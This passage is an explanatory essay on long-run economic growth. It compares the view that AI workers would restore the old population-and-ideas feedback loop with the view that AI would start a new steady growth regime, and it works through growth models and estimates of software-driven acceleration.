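# Would AI restart the old acceleration of economic growth or begin a new growth regime?

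## The growth record that both views try to explain

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. For most of the last 12,000 years, it grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Its growth rate rose several hundredfold over that period but stopped rising in the twentieth century. Some economists and forecasters think artificial intelligence could make growth much faster again, but they disagree about what kind of growth would follow, and this disagreement starts with how they interpret the past.

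Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), dates the first year-on-year growth above 0.03% to around 5000 BCE, the first above 0.3% to around 1400 CE, and the first above 3% to shortly after 1900. The last date is too early. Davidson took the figures from a series that a colleague, David Roodman, had assembled, and which is printed in full in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In that series, growth averaged about 2.1% a year between 1870 and 1913 and passed 3% only after 1950. Even with the later date, the pattern holds, since the first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the second took five or six centuries. If the pattern continued, a third tenfold rise, to 30% a year, would come within decades. Davidson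 calls growth above 30% explosive, and at that rate the world economy would double about every two and a half years.

In the richest countries, by contrast, income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century and has not sped up. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) puts the rate for the United States at roughly 2% for 150 years. Davidson notes that recent data, if anything, point to a slowdown. Growth in the world total is not accelerating now either. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

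Part of the clash comes from comparing two different quantities. GWP is population multiplied by average output per person, and until recently nearly all of its growth came from population. In Roodman's series, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 603 million in 1700, while yearly output per person rose from $400 to $658 (in 1990 dollars). GWP doubled about eight times over that period, and population growth accounts for a little more than seven of those doublings. The 2% figure excludes both population growth and catch-up growth, the fast expansion of poorer countries as they adopt methods that richer ones already use.

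Income per person in the leading economies also went through a large acceleration before its growth became steady. Roodman uses France as a stand-in for these economies because it has good data and was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. French output per person grew by about 0.03% a year from 1 CE to 1820 and by about 1.5% a year from 1820 to 2019.

### Growth rates and doubling times

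A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. For slow and moderate growth, dividing 70 by that percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time. At 2% a year, doubling takes about 35 years, and at 0.03% it takes more than two thousand.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. It can be very slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean fast. The doubling time stays fixed, as it does for money in a savings account with an unchanging interest rate. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with a power of the economy's size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

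The averages in this table follow from Roodman's GWP figures.

| Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | about 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | about 1,200 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | about 550 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | about 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | about 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | about 370 years |
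| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | about 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | about 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |

No single exponential curve comes close to fitting this record. The acceleration was also far from smooth. Growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before it, and the years of the two world wars and the Depression interrupted a steep rise. When the acceleration ended depends on the measure. World output grew fastest in the quarter-century after 1950, when poorer countries were catching up and world population was growing by almost 2% a year. Growth in income per person at the frontier had settled near its present rate several decades earlier.

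### The growth equation

One short equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is the level of GWP, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, Y^B equals 1 and the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets bigger.

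Roodman fitted a version of this equation to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added a small constant term for depreciation and random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention can move GWP off its expected path and affect later growth. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which puts zero, the exponential case, about eleven standard errors away. But the standard error measures how precisely the data determine B on the assumption that one equation with constant values of s and B governed the whole period, and that assumption is in dispute.

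If one ignores the shocks and the depreciation term, B = 0.55 means that the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, each time GWP doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.46, or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the following ones take about 68, 47, 32, 22 and 15 years, and so on. Because each term is a fixed fraction of the last, infinitely many doublings take a finite time of 100 / (1 − 0.68), or roughly 315 years. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take about 308 of those years. After twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, only about eight weeks remain for all the later ones. An exponentially growing economy that started with the same 100-year doubling would need a thousand years for its first ten doublings and would never reach infinity.

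The same thing happens for any B above 0; a smaller B only delays it. The time left is 1 / (B × the current growth rate), so an economy growing at 2% a year with B = 0.55 would have about 91 years left.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, and nobody in this debate expects one to. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed. World population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The median date at which Roodman's own GWP curve reaches infinity is 2047, and he takes such a date to mark the point where an equation stops being a usable description. The equation treats every gain as instantly reinvested, for instance, but real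 innovations take time to spread. Accounting for such lags would rule out infinity but still allow output to become extremely large.

The fitted hyperbola captures the broad shape of the record, but it also misses in some periods where the data are good. Roodman tested it by fitting the model only to the data before a given date and then simulating many possible paths to the next observation. Actual GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, so the industrial revolution was a bigger jump than the earlier record would suggest. Since 1990, actual GWP has been low relative to the simulations. At the 2019 level of GWP, the fitted values of s and B imply growth of about 7% a year, roughly double the actual rate.

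### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE or in 1500 CE. For the earliest dates, Roodman multiplied a guess at population by a subsistence income. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 a year. The populations before 1500 come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who said that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economist Timothy Guinnane writes in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that for most countries the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. Other sources rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since scholars have tended to copy and adjust each other's numbers. There is even less evidence for income per person. Before 1500 there are world estimates only for the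 years 1 and 1000, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption produces at least one doubtful result. In the series, world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land.

Errors in the data matter less for estimates of the long-run pattern than for growth from one century to the next. Roodman adopted error margins of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE and ±25% for 1700. Lowering every figure by an amount that grew with its margin moved the estimate of B to 0.49, and raising the figures in the same way moved it to 0.62. The very long-run acceleration is also robust, because doubling or halving a starting value hardly changes an average taken over ten thousand years. Neither check tests how growth changed from one century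 to the next, and the data are poor at that scale. A 30% error in a single figure changes the measured growth of a century by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is more than the entire growth rate in most centuries before 1700. This makes even the 0.3% threshold unreliable. The series has growth slightly above 0.3% in the eleventh century, then only 0.13% in the seventeenth.

The rival readings of history differ over how growth proceeded between the well-known turning points. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel investigates the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate tended to rise throughout the period from the beginnings of farming to the twentieth century. The alternative is that growth stayed at roughly one pace for a very long time and then shifted to another. It is hard to tell a gradual rise from a few steps when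 the data are guesses about medieval populations.

### The two views

The restored-loop view holds that growth used to accelerate because more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people found more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop because richer societies began having fewer children instead of more, and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems that can replace human workers and researchers would restore the loop, since an economy that produces more can build more of them. Davidson gives the fullest version of this argument and considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

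In the new-regime view, long-run economic growth is a series of regimes, each with a fairly steady pace, and shifts between them are rare and quick. Farming began one regime and industry another, and AI would begin the next. According to *a note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, the main attempt to develop this view is a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the regimes growth modes.

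Both views allow for growth far above today's 3%. They differ on what would happen once AI can do most of the work people do now. On the restored-loop view, the growth rate would keep rising as the economy got bigger, until it was limited by some input that more output can't increase. On the new-regime view, growth would jump to a much higher rate and stay near it. In the equation, the restored loop means a return to a B above zero, while the new regime means a B of zero and a much larger s.

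## How people and ideas multiplied each other until birth rates fell

The restored-loop view attributes past acceleration to a difference between ideas and every other input to production. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use the same plough design at once. Economists call the plough rival and the design non-rival. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what this difference means for growth.

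A patent or encryption can keep people from using a design even though it is non-rival, and firms pay for research because they expect to earn something from the results. Skills are rival, even though they are as intangible as designs. Someone who can add can only be in one place at a time, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. A design remains usable after its inventor's death, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

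Romer's example is a firm that makes hard disks. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) If the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, it makes 4 million megabytes without a second design. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same two factories could make, the firm would have doubled all its inputs, including the design work, and tripled its output to 6 million megabytes.

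Romer made up the 30-megabyte figure, but any improvement in the design would still have more than doubled output. The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Copying every workplace, with its machines and workers, would double output without any new ideas. If ideas improved too, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Increasing returns alone don't make growth accelerate. The amount of land is fixed, so a growing population gets less from each additional worker. Higher output also has to lead to more ideas. Romer didn't think a larger population was enough for this. In his model, the growth rate depends on the economy's stock of trained skills, and he pointed to China and India as countries whose large populations were no substitute for trade with the rest of the world.

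### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, did link ideas to the number of people. The simplest version of his model has three assumptions. The first is about production:

Y = A × P^(1−f) × T^f

Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is population and T is land. The exponent f is land's share of output, meaning that 1% more land would raise output by f%. Since the amount of land doesn't change, we can choose units in which T equals 1. Dividing by P then gives income per person:

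Y / P = A / P^f

With technology held constant, more people means less income for each of them.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income rises above some subsistence level m, population grows until income is back at m, and when income falls below m, population shrinks. Setting A / P^f equal to m and solving for P gives

P = (A / m)^(1/f)

Technology therefore determines how many people there are but leaves their income unchanged. If land's share is one third, which is Kremer's generous estimate, 1/f is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises population by about 3%. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, give the example of Ireland, where the potato allowed a large increase in population in the century before the Great Famine, but living standards did not improve. They also cite an estimate that real wages in England were about the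 same in 1800 as in 1300.

Kremer's third assumption is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are non-rival, everyone can use each invention, and twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = δ × P

Here δ is a constant that measures how inventive the average person is. Population grows 1/f times as fast as technology, so

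growth rate of P = (δ / f) × P

The population growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, so if the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Since income per person stays at m, GWP grows at the same rate. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, where B is the exponent in the growth equation Roodman fitted to GWP.

The relevant population is everyone whose inventions can reach a country. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used technology from all over the world. He found that among regions without contact with one another, those with more people had advanced further.

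Kremer tested the model on 37 estimates of world population going back a million years. In his main regression, population growth is 0.524 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people, and the growth rate at a population of zero is close to zero, as the model implies. If land's share is one third, a billion people raise technology by about 0.17% a year. The table compares the regression's predictions with population growth from each date shown to the next date in his series.

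| Starting year | Population (millions) | Growth per year from the regression | Growth per year in the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.38% | 0.45% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The regression accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, though much of that comes from the last two centuries, when population was far larger and grew far faster than before. Most of the figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which involves a lot of guesswork. Kremer argued that errors in the data bias the results against his model. If a population estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. This is true of random errors,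 but systematic errors in the atlas could still favor his model.

Some poor countries with large populations have produced few inventions for their size. Kremer replied that people may well invent less when they are poor, so a sudden increase in population could reduce the total number of inventions by making everyone poorer. But this would happen only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income, or faster than its seventh power once the model includes machines. And in his account of history, population grows because technology has already improved, so the additional people don't push income down.

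Kremer also considered whether population might have played no part, with each idea making further ideas easier to find. This explanation would fit the historical record only if the growth rate of technology rose eightfold whenever technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. This rules out a model in which the growth of technology depends only on its existing level and that relationship stays constant. The relationship could have weakened in the twentieth century, but Kremer thought this less plausible than a model in which people do the inventing.

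### When ideas get harder to find

In the simple model, a constant number of people improves technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1992 that this didn't fit the decades after the war, when population rose and productivity growth did not. With a slight change of notation, the more general equation is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

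The left-hand side is the amount by which technology rises in a year, and R is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since some researchers find the same things. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles progress. If λ is 3/4, doubling effort multiplies progress by only about 1.7. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and a β of 0 means they don't. If β is 3 and λ is 1, research effort has to rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep the growth rate constant. Theories with a β above zero are called semi-endogenous growth theories.

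Whether growth accelerates now depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. To find the condition, we can add machines to the production equation:

Y = A × K^a × L^b × T^f, with a + b + f = 1

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is labour, and a, b and f are the output shares of capital, labour and land. Before the demographic transition, higher output brought more people as well as more machines. Suppose that K and L both rise in proportion to output. Their combined exponent is 1 − f, so Y is proportional to A × Y^(1−f). Dividing both sides by Y^(1−f) shows that

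Y^f is proportional to A

A 1% improvement in technology therefore raises output by about 1/f percent. If research effort also rises in proportion to output, R^λ is proportional to Y^λ, while A^β is proportional to Y^(βf). Substituting both into the growth equation gives

growth rate of A is proportional to Y^(λ − βf)

Output grows 1/f times as fast as technology, so its growth rate depends on Y in the same way. B is therefore equal to λ − βf, and growth accelerates when

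λ > β × f

If f is small, a little technological progress supports many more people and machines, and the additional research outweighs the greater difficulty of finding ideas. If f is large, most of the gain is lost to crowding on the land. In Kremer's simple model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the condition always holds.

The derivation assumes that capital keeps pace with output, but in a rapidly accelerating economy capital would lag behind. This doesn't change the condition, because when λ equals βf, growth is constant and capital does keep pace. Davidson derives an equivalent condition, a minimum for the combined output share of the accumulable inputs. Roodman shows that his single-variable curve is a special case of standard growth models with several inputs, so it has a basis in theory as well as in the data.

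Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* uses estimates of β from a 2020 study he wrote with Nicholas Bloom and two other economists. The estimates are about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is 3/4. In both cases A stands for total factor productivity, so a 1% rise in A means 1% more output from the same people, machines and land.

This choice of units matters because nobody can count ideas directly. If A stood for the number of ideas, and 1% more ideas raised productivity by only half a percent, the same evidence would give a β of 1.5 instead of 3. The forecast for productivity would not change, but combining a β measured in one unit with a production equation written in the other would give the wrong answer.

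### What the demographic transition changed

Birth rates in western Europe began a lasting decline in the late nineteenth century. According to Galor and Weil, fertility peaked in 1871 in England and Wales and in 1875 in Germany. Davidson dates the break in the old link between output and population to about 1880. World population kept growing, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 5.3 billion in 1990. But the loop between people and ideas depends on additional output leading to additional people, and that had stopped happening in the richest countries.

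Labour therefore became, like land, an input that higher output does not increase. For illustration, Kremer uses output shares of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. With these shares, the transition raises f from 0.1 to 0.7. If λ is 1 and β is 3, βf rises from 0.3, which is below λ, to 2.1, which is above it. The table shows the exponent λ − βf under several assumptions; growth accelerates where the exponent is positive.

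| Assumptions about research | Before: land's share is 0.1 | Before: land's share is 1/3 | After: land and labour's share is 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 1, β = 3 | 0.70 | 0 | −1.10 |
| λ = 3/4, β = 2 | 0.55 | 0.08 | −0.65 |
| λ = 3/4, β = 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

One entry in the middle row equals Roodman's estimate of B, 0.55. This only weakly supports the model, because other reasonable assumptions give anything from 0 to 0.7. The middle column also shows that the condition for past acceleration is met by a smaller margin than it seems. Davidson uses a β of 3.1 with λ equal to 1, which requires land's share to be below about 0.32. He considers this plausible, but Kremer's upper estimate of one third is slightly above that limit. Nobody has measured β for ancient times either, since Bloom and his colleagues studied modern research.

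In the bottom row, growth would keep accelerating even after the demographic transition, because research in this calculation uses machines as well as people and higher output still funds more of it. If only people do research, the transition stops higher output from leading to more research for any β above zero.

In that case technology ends up growing at a steady rate. Let n be the growth rate of the number of researchers, and suppose that it doesn't depend on output. In the equation for the growth rate of A, the numerator R^λ grows at λn a year, and the denominator A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. If technology grows faster than λn/β, the denominator rises faster than the numerator and growth slows down. If technology grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. It settles where the two are equal:

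long-run growth rate of A = λn / β

If β is 3 and λ is 1, increasing the number of researchers by 3% a year would sustain total factor productivity growth of 1% a year. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, productivity growth would fall to about 0.33%. With β at 2 and λ at 3/4, those rates are 1.1% and 0.38%. Productivity can therefore keep growing at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially.

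Kremer calculated a much more optimistic λ/β of 2, instead of roughly one third, by assuming that productivity in the leading economies grew by 2% a year while their population grew by 1%. The difference comes largely from whether n measures population or researchers. The number of researchers has grown much faster than population because a rising share of workers went into research. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Jones that this rising share accounts for 58% of American growth since 1950. Crediting all the growth to population makes each additional person look far more productive than the evidence on research suggests.

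The share of workers in research can't rise forever, and population growth is slowing. Davidson cites a projection from a semi-endogenous model in which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year up to 2100. Population may even start to shrink. In the United Nations figures that Jones used in *The End of Economic Growth?*, women in high-income countries had about 1.7 children on average, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. He calculated that if productivity growth started at 1% and population fell by 1% a year, income per person would level off at 60–90% above its present level.

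### Two explanations for falling birth rates

So far the fall in births has come from outside the model. Kremer's full version includes it by assuming that population growth first rises with income and then falls. This version also explains how income could rise above subsistence. There is a limit to how fast population can grow, while technological progress keeps accelerating. Eventually technology outpaces population, and income rises to the level at which families start having fewer children. Kremer took this drop in fertility from empirical studies and did not derive it from parents' choices.

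Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, published in a journal in 2001, does derive it. In his model parents divide their time between work and raising children, and they need a minimum of consumption to survive. A higher wage affects them in three ways:

- They need fewer hours of work to pay for the minimum, which leaves more time for children.
- They are richer, so they want more of everything, including children.
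- Each hour with a child costs them more in lost earnings, which favours work and consumption over children.

At low wages, the saving on basic needs dominates, so births rise with wages. As wages increase further, the minimum becomes a trivial expense and this effect fades. Jones assumes parents are willing enough to trade children for consumption that the third effect then outweighs the second, so births fall. Deaths also fall as consumption rises. In his fitted version, population growth is about zero at an income of $250 a year, peaks near 1.8% at a few thousand dollars, and returns to about zero at $50,000 (all in 1990 dollars). He fitted this curve to only six points, three of which were rough guesses.

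The model can produce thousands of years of slow growth followed by an industrial revolution without any outside cause. But to match the population record exactly, Jones had to let the share of output that goes to inventors change over time. New ideas per year rose about 110,000-fold between the earliest period in his simulation and the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the help researchers get from earlier ideas for a factor of 4, and the larger share going to inventors for the remaining factor of 245. Jones attributes the larger share to better property rights. He didn't measure the share but solved for the values that made the simulated population fit, so the 245 could include anything else that made people more inventive. Without the share's twentieth-century increase, the industrial revolution in his simulation comes more than 300 years later. Even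 a model built around the feedback between people and ideas needs a large institutional change to get the timing right, which is closer to a shift of regime.

In Galor and Weil's model, published in 2000, parents respond to how fast technology is changing instead of how rich they are. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, and schooling has little value. When methods change quickly, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and education helps children deal with what is new. Parents then choose to have fewer children and educate them more.

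Suppose a family spends 30% of its time on its children. If each child takes up 10% of the family's time without schooling and 15% with it, the family can raise three children without schooling or two with it. In the model, once a family is above subsistence, only faster technological progress changes how many children it has and how much schooling they get. Higher income by itself changes neither.

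This leads to three stages. In the first stage, population is small, progress is slow and parents provide no schooling. Population growth gradually speeds up progress until schooling becomes worthwhile, and educated people then speed it up further. In the second stage, families are still poor enough that higher income lets them have more children. This outweighs the shift towards schooling, so population growth rises. In the third stage, families are above subsistence and higher income no longer leads to more children, so the shift towards schooling reduces births.

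The timing in England is consistent with this account. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 a year in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But incomes were rising too, so we can't tell from these figures whether income or the pace of technological change was responsible. Galor and Weil also cite a study of India's Green Revolution, in which new farming technology raised the return to schooling and enrolment went up. That supports the link from technological change to education, but not the further link to fewer births.

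The two mechanisms differ in how births respond when growth changes. If technological progress stopped in a rich country, births would stay low in Jones's model because people would still be rich. In Galor and Weil's model, schooling would become less valuable and families would have more children, which would help progress recover. Faster progress would reduce births in their model and so hold growth back. Davidson points out that this feedback could keep growth steady, but he doubts that it will, since the United Nations expects fertility to keep falling this century.

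The two models also differ on what happens if population stops growing. In Jones's model, ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate gradually falls towards zero, though income continues to rise. In Galor and Weil's, growth can continue at the same rate forever if schooling also stays constant, because the pace of progress depends on the population's size and education. Their model makes no firm prediction about whether population will grow, shrink or stay constant after the transition.

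## The case that AI labour would close the loop again

Since the demographic transition, higher output has brought more machines but not more workers. Davidson considers what would happen if machines could be workers. In his thought experiment, Google announces that it has built AI robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. The economy's labour is then the sum of human labour and robot labour. Higher output doesn't increase the number of people, but it does pay for robots. If we measure output by the number of robots it could buy, then

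robots added in a year = (share of output invested in robots × output) − robots that wear out

Economists use the same equation for ordinary machines. When machines can do any job, labour again becomes an input that can be accumulated. New ideas raise output, the extra output funds more AI workers, and those workers find more ideas. Davidson distinguishes three periods.

| Period | Feedback | Does more output bring more labour? | Growth in Davidson's account |
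| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before about 1880 | ideas → output → people → ideas | Yes | Accelerating |
| 1880 to the present | ideas → output → richer people → ideas | No | Roughly constant |
| With AI workers | ideas → output → AI systems → ideas | Yes | Accelerating |

The middle row fits income per person in the richest countries better than it fits GWP.

Davidson anticipates the charge that he is claiming "this time is different", and he partly accepts it, because he expects research on AI to yield far more than the average research of the last century. But for most of history, labour increased with output and growth accelerated. In his view, the last 140 years are the exception, and AI would return the economy to its older pattern.

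This answer depends on the theory that people and ideas caused the old acceleration. Davidson's second argument does not need ancient data. In the models economists built to explain growth since 1900, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many people to use them. Handing out more laptops, for example, would raise output at first, but eventually nobody would be left to use another one. An AI system that replaced both the laptop and its user would remove this limit. Davidson finds that with this change, the standard models typically also predict explosive growth.

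### The acceleration condition with AI workers

The condition for accelerating growth is the same as for a growing population:

λ > β × f

As before, λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, β how fast ideas get harder to find, and f the share of output that goes to inputs that do not increase when output does. In Kremer's illustration, the demographic transition raised f from 0.1 to 0.7. AI workers would bring it back down to the share of land and other natural resources, which Trammell and Korinek (2023) put below 5% in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Growth accelerates where the exponent λ − βf, shown in the table, is positive.

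| Assumptions about research | People do the work: f = 0.7 | AI workers: f = 0.1 | AI workers: f = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 1, β = 3 | −1.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| λ = 3/4, β = 2 | −0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| λ = 1, β = 10 | −6.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, ideas get harder to find more than three times as fast as the evidence on modern research suggests, yet growth still accelerates if natural resources have a 5% share. With that share and λ at 1, β would have to reach 20 to stop the acceleration.

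A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1/f percent, which is 1.4% when f is 0.7 and 20% when f is 0.05. The second figure is so much larger because the initial gain in output funds more machines and AI workers, which produce more output to fund still more of them. If a constant share of output goes to research, research effort also rises by 20%. With β at 3, the 1% improvement in technology makes further progress only about 3% harder.

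Trammell and Korinek write the condition as λ/(1 − α) > β, where α is the output share of everything that can accumulate. Since f equals 1 − α, this is the same inequality. They also point out that Kremer's model of ancient population growth has the same form, with people in place of machines. The analogy between AI workers and a growing population is therefore exact in the equations.

The calculation assumes that the resource share stays small while the number of machines grows enormously. If machines can't easily replace natural resources, resources will become the scarce input and their share will rise. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth would stop accelerating once the share reached one third. But that is far above 5%, and human energy use is still less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a substantial period of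 acceleration even if resources eventually hold growth back.

### Three loops that are often merged

Arguments for faster growth often combine three feedback loops that have different requirements and different effects.

In the machine loop, output goes into building more machines and robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so with unlimited resources and unchanging technology the economy would grow at a constant, possibly very high, rate. Suppose instead that resources have a 5% share and technology improves by 1% a year regardless of output. Growth then settles at 1% / 0.05, or 20% a year. In today's economy, where inputs that can be accumulated have a share of about one third, the same technological progress supports growth of only 1.5% a year with a constant population. The machine loop could therefore raise growth more than tenfold and then leave it constant,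 which would fit the new-regime view.

In the research loop, higher output funds more research. If AI does all the research but people must still do the rest of the work, labour remains scarce in production, f stays at 0.7, and with λ at 1 and β at 3 growth doesn't accelerate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the long-run growth rate of technology would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Progress could still be rapid for a period as spending on automated research surged, and that research might find ways to automate production too.

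Davidson's AI-worker scenario combines the machine loop, in which each improvement in technology leads to a much larger increase in output, with the research loop, in which the additional output leads to further improvements.

If AI systems do the research that improves AI software, better software lets the same chips do more research. This software loop can run without higher output or new factories.

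### The software loop with fixed computing power

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a short derivation of what the software loop requires. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that a given amount of computing power can supply, and let β measure how fast improvements to this software get harder to find. If AI does all the research, then

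R = C × A

where R is research effort and C is the computing power devoted to it. Substituting this into the equation for new ideas, δ × R^λ × A^(1−β), gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, software progress speeds up only when λ > β, which is the condition for the whole economy with f equal to 1. This is stricter because computing power is now the fixed input, like land, and nothing amplifies the gain. A 1% improvement in software brings 1% more research effort, while a 1% improvement in technology could bring 20% more in a fully automated economy.

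Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because the AI researchers in the model grow in number without becoming more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

Estimates of λ/β for the whole economy are about one third, far below the 1 that the software loop needs. But software seems to have improved more easily than most technologies. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) collected estimates of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. For AI software they put the ratio at around 1, possibly slightly higher, and they give the software loop about a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress by itself. They also cite an estimate by Davidson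 and Thomas Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It is adjusted upward because better AI software can do new tasks as well as do old ones more efficiently, and downward because researchers have limited computing power for experiments.

Progress would still be fast if the condition were narrowly missed. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so ten doublings, which raise efficiency about a thousandfold, take 45 months. If β is 0.75, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, so the same gain takes 100 months.

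Two hardware loops could help. AI systems could design better chips, and robots could build more of them. For chip design, Davidson and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 4 after several rough adjustments, and they think this loop has about a 65% chance of producing acceleration on its own. They give chip production about 80%, because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot technology would add to that growth. In their model the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 and a hardware loop of 0.5 would produce acceleration together but not separately. They put the probability at about 90% with all three loops running. These figures assume that AI already does all the relevant work and leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

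### What the 2026 models add

Better software helps design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and the revenue from both pays for further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these feedback loops as research sectors that improve one another's productivity inside an economy that finances them. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, the growth curve reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

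Bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as automation spreads to more tasks fast enough. That is a demanding assumption, and so is the assumption that software research is fully automated from the start. The simulation shows how little automation the rest of the economy might need once software research is automated.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the research. In this loop, which they call the core feedback loop, more efficient algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

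- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. One estimate has algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capabilities comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, and this gives a value of 6.5.
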